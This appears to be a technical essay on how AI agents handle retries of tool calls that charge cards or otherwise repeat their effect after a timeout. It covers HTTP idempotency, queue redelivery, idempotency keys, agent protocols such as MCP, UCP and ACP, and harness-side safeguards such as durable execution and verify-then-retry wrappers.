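# Retries by AI Agents on Endpoints Where Repeating a Request Repeats Its Effect

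## Why a request that timed out may already have taken effect

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools. The model writes a tool call, and the software around it (the harness) sends the call as a request to an outside service and adds the service's reply to the model's context. Many calls only read data, but others charge cards, send email or start deployments, and repeating one of those requests often repeats the action. This becomes a problem when no reply comes. Programmers of networked systems have dealt with missing replies for decades, but the problem takes a slightly different form with agents, and in 2026 several research groups began to measure how agents handle it.

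Suppose an agent posts a 40-dollar charge to a payment service and gets a timeout error after thirty seconds. The error is the same whether or not the customer was charged. If the charge did not go through, posting it again bills the customer correctly, but if it did, the customer is billed 80 dollars in total.

### What a timeout leaves open

The request to charge the customer's card goes through several systems before the charge happens. The harness passes the call to an HTTP client, a library that handles the web's request protocol. The client opens a connection and sends the request, which may go through a proxy and a load balancer before reaching one of the payment service's machines. That machine may send part of the work to another company. Once the charge has gone through, a reply returns along the same route. The client's timer runs throughout, and the request times out at thirty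 seconds.

When a payment request times out, the client knows only that no reply arrived in time. The request may have been lost before it reached the service, leaving the card uncharged, or the service may have charged the card and its reply been lost on the way back (a lost acknowledgement). The client can't tell which happened. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes this as a split between the response channel, which carries what the agent sees, and the effect channel, which carries what happens on the server. It calls a tool atomic when its response *r* faithfully encodes the change from one state of the world to the next, written *r* ≡ (*S* → *S′*). Much agent software treats every tool as atomic, although a payment endpoint reached over a network is not.

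Adding more messages doesn't fix this. If the service asks the client to confirm that the reply arrived, that confirmation can also be lost, leaving the service unsure whether the client got the reply. Whichever side sends the last message can't be sure it got through. TCP, the transport protocol under much web traffic, doesn't solve the problem either, because it discards repeated data only within one connection. If the connection breaks and the client sends the charge again over a new one, TCP treats the second copy as new data.

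*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) calls two hidden outcomes of a request observation-equivalent if they produce the same response with the same probability, and if every read made before the effect becomes visible returns the same result under both. Li also tested whether agents could tell such outcomes apart, using a sandbox of simulated services called Limbo. In pairs of runs that differed only in whether the timed-out write had taken effect, the agent's first action after the timeout agreed 87% of the time, compared with 82% for two independent runs of the same situation. The agents were reacting to the error, which did not indicate whether the write had taken effect.

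An HTTP error can also be ambiguous. A server can make a charge, hit a fault while preparing its response, and return HTTP 500, the generic "internal server error". This is arguably more dangerous than a timeout because it looks more like a definite failure.

### Five things that may have happened

Li sorts the hidden outcomes of a write into five types. The table applies them to the 40-dollar charge and shows the final number of charges. A blind retry means sending the charge again without checking and without a key that prevents duplicates.

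| What happened at the service | What the agent sees | Charges if the agent stops | Charges after one blind retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not executed | Timeout | 0 | 1 |
| Executed, reply lost | Timeout | 1 | 2 |
| Still in flight, executes later | Timeout | 1 | 2 |
| Partly executed (a batch of ten customers, five done) | Timeout | 5 of 10 customers charged | 5 customers charged twice, 5 once |
| Executed twice | Usually success | 2 | 3, if anything prompts a retry |

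In the in-flight case, or late commit, the request reaches a slow service and the client times out while the work is still queued. The timeout may not cancel that work. An agent that checks for a charge at that moment will correctly find none. It then posts the charge again, the original goes through a minute later, and the customer pays twice. In Limbo, the late request takes effect 90 simulated seconds after the agent sends it or, in a harsher variant, anywhere from 40 seconds to two hours after.

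The row for partial execution uses a batch because a single 40-dollar charge can hardly be half done. To repair the batch correctly, the agent must find out which five charges are missing and send those. A timeout at least gives the agent a reason to check, but Mansoor and colleagues point out that a service may also report success when only some of the intended effects went through.

Double execution usually produces no error. The transport between the agent and the database delivers one request twice (redelivery), the service acts on both copies, and the agent receives a normal confirmation. In an Internet draft on retrying HTTP requests, Nottingham calls this a replay, as opposed to a retry, and warns that the client may have no indication of it. Even an agent with perfect judgement about retries would leave this customer 40 dollars short, because it never has to decide whether to retry.

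*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) uses a narrower version of the table, in which the agent has seen a timeout and then a lookup that returned "not found". The original request may have failed for good, may still be running, or may have taken effect before the lookup caught up. An unprotected retry creates a duplicate in two of these three situations, while waiting or giving up leaves the work undone in one. The benchmark weights the situations equally for scoring, but the weights don't reflect how often each occurs in production. Where most timeouts come from requests that never arrived, blind retries will appear to work nearly all the time.

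### Which HTTP requests are safe to repeat

A request is idempotent if sending it several times has the same effect as sending it once, so repeating it does no harm. Marking an invoice as paid is idempotent, but adding a 40-dollar charge is not, because sending that request twice charges 80 dollars. HTTP, the protocol behind most web endpoints, builds this distinction into its methods, the verbs at the start of each request.

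*HTTP Semantics* (RFC 9110; Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022) defines a method as idempotent if several identical requests have the same intended effect on the server as one. GET, which only reads, is idempotent, as are DELETE and PUT, which replaces whatever is at an address with the content in the request. POST, which sends data for the service to process in its own way, is not defined as idempotent. IANA's *Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP) Method Registry* (2014) officially lists which methods are idempotent. Creating a charge is typically a POST, so it is a non-idempotent write unless the service has been designed to make it idempotent.

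The definition of idempotence covers only the request's intended effect. PUT is still idempotent if the server logs every copy of a request or its second reply differs from the first. The guarantee also depends on the service implementing the method as specified. If a badly designed endpoint adds a new charge on every PUT, retrying the request adds another charge, even though PUT is defined as idempotent.

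Section 9.2.2 of RFC 9110 allows a client to retry an idempotent request automatically if the connection fails before the client has read the response. The client should not automatically retry a request whose method is not idempotent unless it has some way of knowing that this particular request is idempotent anyway, or of detecting that the service never applied the original. Proxies, which relay requests on behalf of others, must not automatically retry non-idempotent requests under any circumstances. A client also should not automatically retry an automatic retry that has failed.

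Software follows this rule unevenly. According to the specification, some clients guess whether a retry is safe, for instance by repeating a POST when an idle connection closed before any part of a response arrived. Nottingham reports that some browsers and intermediaries retry automatically but inconsistently, arguably against the spirit of the rule.

Both exceptions also apply to agents. A payment service can make its POST safe to repeat by accepting an idempotency key, an identifier that the caller attaches to one intended charge so that the service can recognise a duplicate request. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena and Dalal, 2024) proposes a standard header for this key, intended to make POST and PATCH (a method for partial updates) tolerant of faults like the timeout on the 40-dollar charge.

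Finding that the service has not applied the original request isn't enough to justify a retry, because the request may still commit after the check. Liu and colleagues therefore require either that a valid key protect the repeat or that the evidence rule out every possibility except that the original request has ended, had no effect, and can have none later. An empty search result doesn't establish this second condition, but a status query might if the service distinguishes "failed" from "still pending".

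### Queues that deliver a message more than once

The payment service probably has the same problem internally. Many services put a message on a queue ("charge this card 40 dollars") for a separate worker program to act on, instead of doing the work while the caller waits. The worker has to send the queue a confirmation when it finishes, and it can crash after charging the card but before sending it.

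If the worker marks the message as done before charging the card, a crash between the two steps loses the charge. If it charges the card first, a crash at that point leaves the message on the queue, and the next worker charges the card again. Most systems are designed to risk a repeat rather than a loss. They guarantee at-least-once delivery, meaning the message will arrive, possibly more than once.

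Amazon's SQS, a widely used message queue, can deliver the same message more than once even when nobody has made a mistake and no worker has crashed. AWS's *Amazon SQS at-least-once delivery* explains that the service stores copies of each message on several servers. If one of those servers is unavailable when a worker deletes the message, its copy survives, and a worker may receive the message again later. AWS describes this as rare and advises developers to write applications that aren't harmed by processing the same message twice.

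That advice is the standard solution. The sender keeps sending until it gets a reply, so at least one copy arrives, and the receiver records what it has already done and ignores duplicates. Both halves are needed to produce an exactly-once effect, such as one charge however many messages were sent. The receiver's half would still be needed even if the transport guaranteed exactly-once delivery. Brooker (2014) imagines a queue with that guarantee and asks what happens to the consumers behind it, which change something in the outside world. A worker can still fail after charging the card but before recording the charge. Brooker knows of no neat solution that covers all side effects and suspects that none exists, but he thinks idempotent tasks work very well in practice.

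Deduplication also has limits. AWS's *Exactly-once processing in Amazon SQS* describes a second type of queue, called FIFO, which drops a repeated send within a five-minute interval, so a retry after six minutes is not caught. The queue can be configured to recognise repeats by a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the message body. It would then also drop the second of two separate 40-dollar charges if they had identical wording and were sent within the five minutes, and it would treat a repeated message with one altered character as new.

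### Records that exist but do not show up yet

When a timeout leaves it unclear whether a charge went through, the natural response is to check before retrying, which is known as verify-then-retry. The agent asks the payment service for the customer's recent charges (a read-back) and posts the charge again only if it isn't listed. This works when the charge went through but the acknowledgement was lost, provided that the list is up to date.

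After a request times out, a check often fails to show a change that has already taken effect. Large services keep several copies of their data and answer queries from whichever copy is convenient, and a new record takes time to reach all of them. Search indexes lag for similar reasons. Liu and colleagues cite Amazon's EC2 API as a production system whose documentation describes this delay. Mansoor and colleagues treat it as a distinct failure mode called delayed visibility, in which the action succeeds but the check returns the old state, so the agent concludes that it has to try again.

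In Li's formula, a read at time *t* reflects only the effects committed before *t* − λ, where λ is the lag. In Limbo, λ is 120 seconds for the ticket search and for the mail service's record of sent messages, and 180 seconds for one social platform's list of posts. Another platform has no such list, so an agent can't check its posts there however long it waits.

An agent can wait out a service's documented lag and still miss a charge, because the lag starts when the service makes the charge, and the agent doesn't know when that happens. Suppose a payment service's list of charges lags by 120 seconds. The agent sends its charge at second 0, gets a timeout at second 30, waits the 120 seconds the documentation calls for, and queries the list at second 150. But the service was slow and only made the charge at second 90, so the charge will not appear before second 210. The agent finds nothing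 and bills the customer again.

### Where the second request comes from

In ordinary software, a programmer decides in advance what to do after a timeout, but in an agent system a retry can start in at least four places, and these retries may not be coordinated.

The HTTP client is the lowest of these layers. Browsers are fairly cautious about retrying. Zhang (2025), commenting on the web's fetch standard, wrote that Safari automatically retries GET and other read-only methods in some situations. The libraries that companies provide for calling their services can retry more freely. Li modelled what he describes as common client defaults as up to three automatic retries after a timeout, a server error or a rate limit, with growing pauses in between, regardless of whether the request was a charge or a lookup.

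The harness sits above the client and may also retry failed tool calls. Retries by either one are invisible to the model. If the client posts a 40-dollar charge, loses the reply, and successfully posts the charge again, the model receives a single confirmation, with nothing to indicate that the customer paid twice.

Resuming a workflow can also repeat a request. Long agent jobs save their progress so that they don't have to start over after a crash. If the process dies after sending a charge but before recording that it did, the restarted process runs the step again because it is still marked unfinished. In *issue 30 idempotence*, dtornow225 describes a queue worker that fails this way. It takes a request, crashes before acknowledging it, and receives the same request again after a monitor restarts it, possibly after other requests have gone ahead. This reordering can cause harm even if each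 request is idempotent.

The model can also retry by making another tool call after it receives a timeout error, which multiplies the client's own retries. A client with three automatic retries may send the request for one tool call four times. If the model then calls the tool again, the client may have sent up to eight charge requests, while the model has received only two timeout errors.

When the model retries a request, it composes a new call from its context, and nothing forces the new call to match the old one. A client, by contrast, resends the request it already holds, and a workflow engine typically replays a stored step. The model may change the description "Invoice 118" to "Invoice #118, second attempt". A human bookkeeper would recognise the same charge, but software that detects repeats by comparing requests would treat it as a different one. A hash of the body changes completely,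 and a check for an identical earlier call lets the new one through.

This problem affects idempotency keys too. In Limbo, as at the payment company Stripe, a repeated key with the same details returns the original charge, and a repeated key with different details is rejected. A model that keeps the key but rewords the description therefore gets a confusing error, but the retry does not charge the customer again. Changing the key is worse, because the service then treats the retry as a separate purchase. Li found two retries in which the agent had made up a new key, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, compared with 432 that kept the original key. Both produced duplicates. Liu and colleagues provoked a related mistake by placing an unrelated key in view next to the valid one. One OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, made 48 retries without either a valid key or proof of failure, and all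 of them used the unrelated key.

A generic retry loop in a client library has only the request and the error code. The model also has the task in its context, so it can check whether this customer has already paid this invoice, wait and check again, or escalate the doubtful charge to a human.

Three components can stop the second 40-dollar charge. The payment endpoint can detect the repeated request and skip the charge, the harness can check or tag the request before sending it, or the model can find out what happened to the first request before making another call.

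## The case for idempotency keys at the endpoint

The main argument for preventing duplicates at the endpoint is that the payment service has a record of whether the customer paid, while the model and the harness can only guess after a timeout. The service can check that record just before it acts on a request, when the check is most reliable. If it does this properly, callers don't have to work out whether an earlier request succeeded. The HTTP client can retry three times, the workflow engine can replay the step, and the model can call the tool again, but the customer is charged the 40 dollars only once.

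Two requests to charge the same card 40 dollars may be one payment sent twice or two separate payments. The service can't tell which from the amount and card number. Only the caller knows which it intended, so the service needs that information from the caller. An idempotency key provides it, because requests with the same key belong to the same intended charge.

### One charge with a key

Suppose the 40 dollars are for invoice 118. Before sending anything, the client generates a random key, K1, and saves it with the invoice. It then posts the charge with K1 in a header. The service looks for K1 in its records, finds nothing, and inserts a row to reserve the key. It makes the charge and writes the result into the same row. The reply gets lost, so the client times out after thirty seconds and resends the request with K1. This time the service finds the row, skips the charge and returns the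 stored result, so the client gets the confirmation it missed.

The service has to save the key and the charge together, because a crash between the two saves can lead to a second charge, as it can with a queue worker. A database transaction, which saves all of its changes or none, prevents this when the charge is an entry in the service's own database, such as a debit from a prepaid balance. A card payment also changes another company's systems, which the transaction doesn't cover, so the service has to send that company a key as well. AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP04 Implement idempotent task execution patterns*, a guide for people who build agents, recommends passing the key, or one derived from it, through every step of a workflow and to any external system that accepts one.

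With K1 in place, retrying is safe in most of the situations a timeout can hide. If the first request never arrived, the service treats the retry as new and charges the card. If the original is stuck in a queue and the retry overtakes it, the retry makes the charge. K1 has already been used when the original arrives, so the card isn't charged again. Redelivery is harmless too, since both copies carry K1. Li gives a formal proof that keys suffice and runs agents with a key available on every write.

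Requests that stop partway are harder to handle, and the two versions of Stripe's API treat them differently. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, version 1 saves the status code and body of the first response and returns them on every retry, even if that response was a 500 error. In version 2, a retry never repeats an operation that succeeded, but Stripe tries to complete work that failed or stopped partway and then returns an updated response.

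The version 1 rule prevents duplicates but can leave an agent unable to tell whether a charge went through. The server may return a 500 error after a successful charge, and retrying with K1 returns the same error. Retrying with a new key would get a new response but risk a second charge. The agent needs another way to check the first charge.

### Simultaneous, altered, expired and late keys

A second request with K1 can arrive while the service is still working on the first. The service has claimed the key but has no result to return yet. In the proposed standard for the Idempotency-Key header, Jena and Dalal recommend replying with HTTP 409 ("Conflict"), after which the caller may repeat the request unchanged. Stripe's version 1 doesn't save a result for a request that conflicts with one in progress, so the caller can retry it. According to its documentation, Cintra's API also sends a header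 specifying a 30-second wait.

All of this depends on the service claiming the key before it starts the work. dzbuild, another API provider, stores a response only once the first request has finished, and warns that two simultaneous duplicates can both execute. AWS advises developers to look for an existing result, run the operation if there is none, and record the outcome with a conditional write, which fails if a record already exists. This stops two parallel retries from both creating a record, but both can still run the operation first and charge the customer twice. To prevent that, the service has to make the conditional write before the charge.

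Stripe rejects a request that reuses K1 with different details. Stripe's *Requests that reuse idempotency tokens but alter request parameters* (2015) introduced this check. Before that, Stripe returned an error only when a caller reused a key at a different endpoint. The error protects against missed payments as much as duplicates. Without it, an agent that mistakenly reused K1 for a 60-dollar charge could receive the stored confirmation for the 40-dollar one and consider both paid.

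A model may reword the description when it retries a request, so how strictly the service compares the retry with the original matters more with agents than with ordinary clients. Jena and Dalal let the service compute a fingerprint from the whole request or only from selected fields. If the service fingerprints the whole request, a retry with the description changed to "Invoice #118, second attempt" causes an error. If it uses only the amount, the customer and the invoice number, it would recognise the repeat and return the stored result. For endpoints that expect agents as callers, using selected fields seems clearly better, provided that those fields include everything that changes what the customer pays for.

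Services keep keys for a limited time. Stripe can remove version 1 keys once they are at least 24 hours old, and it treats a later request with a removed key as new. By default, the payment company Checkout.com keeps keys for 24 hours in production and 120 seconds in its test environment (*Idempotency*, 2024). Banked, another payment company, keeps keys for 30 days.

Any of the production periods is long enough for a client that retries within seconds, but agent jobs can pause for much longer. For example, a charge might time out at five on Friday afternoon, and the agent might hand the case to a human who tells it to try again at nine on Monday, 64 hours later. The agent correctly reuses K1, but Stripe may no longer have it, in which case the customer pays again. In Checkout.com's test environment, a three-minute wait would produce the same duplicate.

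Adding an idempotency key only on the retry doesn't prevent a repeated effect. Bakkt's *Optional Idempotency-Key on POST and PUT* (2026) describes a header that callers may send on selected operations. If they omit it, Bakkt processes the request as usual, without protection. If an agent sends a request without a key, gets a timeout and then adds a key to its retry, the service has no record of that key, so it treats the retry as a new request and carries it out.

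The service can prevent this mistake by requiring the key. Under Jena and Dalal's proposal, if a request omits a required key, the service should return HTTP 400 with a link to the documentation. The agent then gets a definite refusal before any money moves and can resend the request with a key.

### How the caller makes the key

The service can tell retries from new purchases only if the keys it receives are correct. The simplest mistake is to generate a new random key for every attempt. Each retry then looks like a new purchase, and the endpoint doesn't deduplicate it.

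A developer seems to have run into this on Square's forum, in *Idempotency Issue Causing Duplicate Payment Attempts Through the Square Payments API Integration*. The developer's site was supposed to reuse its keys on retries, but some customers still paid twice during slow periods or after refreshing the page. Someone replied that the cause is almost always a new key on the retry, and advised generating one key per checkout before the first attempt, storing it with the order on the server, and reading it from there every time. The developer accepted that some paths through the code might be creating new keys, but nobody in the thread confirmed this probable cause from the logs.

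The advice is to generate one random key per intended action. This works well, but the caller needs durable storage and a way to connect a retry with the original intention. In a web shop, the order record provides that connection. An agent relies instead on a conversation, which the harness may shorten or lose in a restart, and on a model that may miscopy a long random string.

AWS's guide recommends making the key by hashing the workflow's ID, the type of task and the request body, so that a restarted process can recompute the key without having saved it. The guide warns against timestamps and against random identifiers generated at retry time. Jena and Dalal recommend a random identifier. The two recommendations are compatible in principle, since the caller can generate a random key before the first attempt and save it for retries.

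Deriving the key from a hash of the request body is less reliable when an agent writes the body. AWS's guide says that the same logical operation always produces the same key, but this is true only if software rebuilds the same body each time. If a model rewords the description on a retry, or writes the amount as 40.00 instead of 40, the hash produces a new key. The service finds no earlier request under that key, so it treats the retry as a new request and returns no error.

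Hashes can also merge payments that the user meant to be separate. Suppose a parent asks an agent to pay the club fees for two children. Both fees are 40 dollars, both go to the same club, and the agent writes "Club fee, October" each time. The two request bodies are identical, so a hash of the body gives both payments the same key. The service returns the first payment's result for the second request, the agent reports success, and the club is 40 dollars short. Adding the workflow's ID, as AWS recommends, doesn't separate them if the agent pays both in the same workflow.

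Mansoor and colleagues add the time. Their key is

*k* = hash(agent ID, action type, payload, time bucket),

where a time bucket is a fixed interval, so that everything within it counts as the same moment. With five-minute buckets, a charge at 10:04:50 falls in the bucket that began at 10:00. If it times out after thirty seconds and the agent computes a key for the retry at 10:05:20, the retry is in the next bucket and gets a new key. If the original request is equally likely to fall anywhere in a bucket of length *B*, a retry *d* seconds later gets a new key with probability *d*/*B*, as long as *d* is no greater than *B*. For a thirty-second delay and a five-minute bucket, that is 10%. If the agent waits another two minutes before retrying, it rises to 50%.

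Longer buckets reduce this risk but merge more of the payments that should be separate. When payloads are identical, the hash can't distinguish a retry after *d* seconds from a second intended payment after *d* seconds. With buckets of *B* seconds, it handles the retry correctly with probability 1 − *d*/*B* and the second payment with probability *d*/*B*. These probabilities add up to one, so changing the bucket length only shifts errors from one kind to the other.

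The bucket boundary causes fewer problems in Mansoor and colleagues' algorithm than this suggests. The algorithm takes the key as an input and passes the same key to each attempt, so a boundary doesn't affect its own retries. The problem arises when something recomputes the key, for instance because the model makes a new tool call or the process restarts.

The table compares the methods. The right answers are one charge, one charge and two charges.

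| How the caller makes the key | Identical retry | Retry with a reworded description | Second identical payment that the user intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, new for each attempt | 2 charges | 2 charges | 2 charges |
| Random, one per intended action, saved before the first attempt | 1 charge | 1 charge, possibly with an error | 2 charges |
| Hash of the request body | 1 charge | 2 charges | 1 charge |
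| Hash of workflow ID, task type and body (AWS) | 1 charge | 2 charges | 1 charge in the same workflow, 2 in different ones |
| Hash of agent, action, payload and time bucket (Mansoor and colleagues), recomputed each time | 1 charge in the same bucket, 2 across a boundary | 2 charges | 1 charge in the same bucket, 2 across a boundary |

Only the saved key gets all three right, because it alone represents the intention rather than the wording. A hash can come close if it leaves out everything the model writes and uses stable identifiers, such as an invoice number and a workflow step number, but such keys are easier to guess. Jena and Dalal warn that attackers who guess a key may retrieve another client's stored response, and they suggest that services combine the key with client-specific information before looking it up. Stripe also advises against using email addresses or other personal identifiers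 as keys.

### The proposed HTTP standard

Many companies have implemented keys, but after six years there is still no finished standard for them. Jena and Dalal made the first proposal as individuals in *The Idempotency HTTP Header Field* (2020), and a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the web's technical standards, later adopted it. Their seventh numbered version, from October 2025, expired in April 2026. A new version followed on 22 October 2026, with Dmitrii Tishkin as a third author. This draft is active but expires on 25 April 2027 unless the authors renew it. Like every Internet draft, it carries a notice that people should cite it only as work in progress.

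The October draft lists nine organisations or projects that use the Idempotency-Key header, among them Stripe, Adyen and Worldpay, and ten more that implement the idea in other ways. PayPal calls its header PayPal-Request-Id, the bank BBVA uses X-Unique-Transaction-ID, and Square expects a field in the request body. A programmer who integrates one payment company looks up the right name once, but an agent with a general HTTP tool may call several of these services in a day, and a correctly made key sent under the wrong name probably protects nothing. The draft allows a client to send the header to any service as a statement of intent, but cautions that the client can't assume the service will support it unless it knows so beforehand.

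### Hints in the Model Context Protocol

Many agents reach services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for describing tools to models and calling them. An MCP server can label a tool with idempotentHint to indicate whether repeating a call with the same arguments is safe. If the server doesn't set the hint, the client should assume that repeating the call is unsafe. A post about these labels gives "safe to retry on failure" as an example of what a client might conclude from a positive hint (Model Context Protocol maintainers, 2026).

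The label doesn't make a tool idempotent, though, and a server can mislabel a tool, by mistake or on purpose. The reference page for the official C# library, Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, tells clients never to base decisions about tool use on labels from servers they don't trust. The maintainers also acknowledge that many servers don't provide labels and that clients vary in how strictly they apply the cautious defaults.

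Their post proposes a test for new labels: a label that is useful only when true is a contract, and it belongs in a part of the system that can enforce it. The existing idempotentHint arguably fails this test. A client benefits from the hint only by relying on it, but one that retries a charge because of a false hint bills the customer twice. Even a true hint covers only repeated calls with the same arguments, and a model doesn't reliably repeat its arguments.

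The July 2026 revision of MCP makes the need for idempotency keys more pressing. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) removes clients' ability to reconnect to a broken response stream and collect the messages they missed. A client whose stream breaks now loses the request in progress and must issue it again with a new request ID, so a server can't use the ID to recognise the repeat. This rule is harmless for a search tool, but it comes close to prescribing a blind retry for a tool that charges cards. The list of changes doesn't include an idempotency key.

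The same revision moves long-running tasks into an optional extension, where the server returns a handle the client can use to check the task's status. That would let an agent follow a slow charge instead of repeating it, but only if the agent receives the handle. A developer can also add an idempotency key to a tool's own arguments, and protocols built on MCP do this.

### What the shopping protocols require

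The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which lets agents shop at participating businesses, has the clearest requirement. The April 2026 version of its *Checkout Capability* requires a UUID (a standard 128-bit identifier) as the key for complete_checkout, the tool that places the order, and for cancel_checkout. Shopify applies the same rule at the endpoints of the shops it hosts. The tools that create and update a checkout session don't require a key.

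The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), which Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* describes as the joint creation of Stripe, OpenAI and Meta, is less strict. ACP's *Checkout* lists Idempotency-Key as an optional header, although it defines an error type called request_not_idempotent. OpenAI's *Agentic commerce in production*, however, sets tests for merchants before they go live. These include repeating create and complete calls with the same key, and the merchant must return an error if the parameters don't match.

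Neither protocol is quite as exposed as the missing requirements suggest, because the checkout session provides some of the protection a key would. An extra unpaid session costs the buyer nothing. An ACP merchant should also return 409 when asked to complete a session that is already complete, which blocks a second order from that session even if the agent sent no key.

Both safeguards fail when the agent starts over. Suppose an agent sends complete_checkout, loses the reply, and starts again with create_checkout. It gets a new session, attaches a new key to the new purchase, as UCP requires, and buys the same jeans a second time. Every component has followed its specification, but the buyer wanted only one pair. The key doesn't prevent the second purchase because it identifies only an attempt to pay for a particular session.

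UCP also puts the key in the tool call's arguments when an agent connects through MCP. The specification requires the client to include it, but in many harnesses the model writes the arguments. Unless the harness fills in this field, the model has to make up a UUID and copy it exactly into any retry.

The protocols could also use error codes more consistently. In the IETF draft, 409 means that the original request is still running and the caller should try again later, while 422 means that a key was reused with different content. OpenAI's tests, Cintra and Banked use 409 for a key reused with different content, a request the caller mustn't simply repeat. In ACP, 409 can also mean that the order has gone through. An agent that acts on the code alone will sometimes wait for something that has already happened, or abandon a key that it should have kept. Cintra partly avoids this problem by including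 a separate reason in its reply.

AP2, another agent payment protocol, concentrates on whether an agent has permission to pay, and uses documents called mandates to establish this. It requires deterministic code to handle validation and processing, even where an agent fills the role involved. People who favour endpoint keys apply much the same principle to retries. They let the model decide what to buy and use ordinary code to ensure that the purchase happens only once.

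### Endpoints that accept no key

The main objection is that many endpoints that change something don't support idempotency keys, so the agent's developer can't use them there. Payment companies have had strong reasons to build this feature, but agents also send messages, book rooms, open tickets and edit customer records, often through services whose designers expected a human to notice duplicates.

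Support is patchy even at companies that offer keys. Bakkt accepts them for selected operations, and Checkout.com lists eight endpoints. In one Salesforce interface, only one resource supports idempotent writes. At dzbuild, two routes require the header but never store their responses, so they cannot replay the original response to a retry. On two others, which create access keys and webhooks, a retry with the same idempotency key can create a duplicate, and dzbuild tells callers to check the existing list first. These examples all come from companies that document idempotency, so they probably understate the gap elsewhere.

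A service's owner can add deduplication without rewriting its endpoints by using a gateway, a server that sits in front of an API and sees every request. An answer in the Google developer forum thread *Agentic commerce integration using apigeex* recommends this for a UCP integration that uses Google's Apigee gateway. According to the answer, UCP's rules for shopping carts require servers to store each key they receive, along with the result, for at least 24 hours. Cintra does something similar in middleware, a shared layer of code that all its requests pass through, so none of its endpoints needs its own configuration.

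This is a good reply for a company with dozens of old endpoints, and it covers the common case where the request finished but the reply was lost between the gateway and the agent. But the gateway is also a client of the service behind it. If it forwards the charge and gets no answer, it has the same problem the agent had. It must either store an error for a charge that may have gone through or allow a retry that may repeat the charge. It also can't commit its record in the same transaction as the charge, and it won't detect a duplicate delivery from a queue behind it.

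The gateway's protection also depends on its key store. When the store is unavailable, Cintra processes requests without protection instead of rejecting them. This keeps the service running and is reasonable for many kinds of request. However, an outage that takes down the key store may well cause timeouts too, so the protection could disappear just when agents are retrying most. Rejecting requests would avoid duplicates but would stop all payments until the store recovers.

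The service's owner also has to install the gateway. Someone whose agent uses a booking site without keys can't put one in front of the site's servers. They can run a similar program on their own side, but it would record only the requests the agent sent and would have to query the site to determine which took effect. Mansoor and colleagues accept this limit for endpoints without keys. Checking before a retry still prevents many duplicates there, but leaves a small window in which two requests can both go through.

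## The case for a protective layer between model and endpoint

A developer who can't add idempotency keys to a booking site usually controls the harness that sends it requests. Every tool call goes through the harness, so ordinary code there can record each write, check after a timeout whether it took effect, and decide whether to send it again without involving the model. Unlike teaching a particular model to handle timeouts, this protection still works when the developer switches to a different model.

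The harness can also keep a more reliable copy of a request than the model, which may reword its call on a retry. tianpan.co's *Exactly-Once Was Hard Before Your Agent Could Retry Itself* (2026) points out that the model may also round a number differently or add a field it left out the first time. Harness code can save the exact request and resend it with the same key. If it saves the request to disk, the copy survives a crash or a shortened conversation. When two agents work on the same invoice, the harness may be the only part of the caller's software that handles both charges.

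A protective layer can add little delay. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes one that adds 7.7 microseconds to each step, while a typical tool call takes between 50 milliseconds and 10 seconds. Connecting a tool to it takes about 17 lines of code.

A layer that only retries offers no protection. Li found that automatic retries in the client made agents less likely to carry out each action exactly once. The layer also needs a way to avoid repeating a request that has already worked.

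### Replaying a record of completed steps

Durable execution means saving the result of each step in a workflow, so that a restarted process can continue where the old one stopped. Platforms such as Temporal and AWS Step Functions offer it.

Suppose a job has to charge 40 dollars for invoice 118, mark the invoice as paid and email a receipt. The workflow engine writes an entry to durable storage before the charge, sends the request, and saves the result when the reply arrives. The process then dies while marking the invoice as paid. A new process runs the job from the start, but at the charge it uses the saved result instead of calling the payment service again. The customer pays once, and the job continues with the invoice.

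With an agent, the engine must also save the model's outputs. Otherwise the restarted model may choose different steps or word the charge differently, and the engine can't match the new call to the saved result. AgentRewind, one of the systems Li reviews, returns an agent's context and files to an earlier checkpoint but replays calls to outside services from its log.

The danger is that the process stops after the payment service has charged the card but before the engine has saved the result. As with a queue worker, rerunning unfinished steps will then bill some customers twice, and skipping them will leave some unbilled. Saving the result faster shortens this gap but doesn't eliminate it.

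Mohammadi and colleagues killed their prototype at four points around an effect, 50 times at each. When they killed it after the effect but before the log marked the effect as done, they found no duplicates and no lost effects. When they killed it just before the effect, the log held the same pending entry, and all 50 effects were lost. This suggests that the prototype doesn't rerun pending steps on its own, and so avoids duplicates but can lose effects. These were unit tests of a single process with a local database, and the researchers don't claim exactly-once effects after crashes in a distributed system.

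The engine can resolve a pending step by resending the charge under the saved key, if the service accepts keys, or by querying the charge's status, if the service offers a lookup. If the service offers neither, a human has to find out whether the charge went through. OpenOnce, a system that Liu and colleagues mention, combines durable receipts with a reconciliation procedure that depends on what each tool supports.

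*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how agents recover from faults, defines a closely related failure in which the client receives the confirmation but crashes before saving it. The benchmark doesn't test this failure because its harness couldn't reproduce it faithfully. The crash that matters most for durable execution has therefore had very little testing with agents.

### Checking before a retry

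A verify-then-retry wrapper is a function that the harness puts around a tool. The version that Mansoor and colleagues published in August 2026 works as follows:

1. The wrapper sends the request with an idempotency key.
2. If the reply reports success or a definite failure, the wrapper passes that result on.
3. If the reply is ambiguous, as a timeout is, the wrapper waits and then checks whether the intended effect exists.
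4. If the effect exists, the wrapper reports success. If the effect is absent, it sends the request again with the same key. If the check is inconclusive, it sends nothing and starts another round.
5. After *N* rounds, the wrapper reports failure.

The check tests a postcondition, a statement that is true only if the action fully succeeded. For an invoice entry it is

*C*(*S′*) = [row exists] ∧ [invoice ID matches the request] ∧ [amount matches the request],

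where *S′* is the state of the world after the call. A check for the row alone would accept a half-written entry. Developers have to write these conditions by hand for each task, because the API call itself doesn't reveal everything the task requires.

A crash can still cause a duplicate request because the wrapper's first step is to send the request. Suppose the payment service charges the card and the process dies before the wrapper has recorded or returned anything. The restarted job calls the wrapper again, and the wrapper repeats the charge because it checks for an earlier one only after an ambiguous reply. An idempotency key prevents the second charge if the endpoint accepts keys and the new process produces the same one. Checking before the first attempt too would catch many of these cases, but it would add a read to every write.

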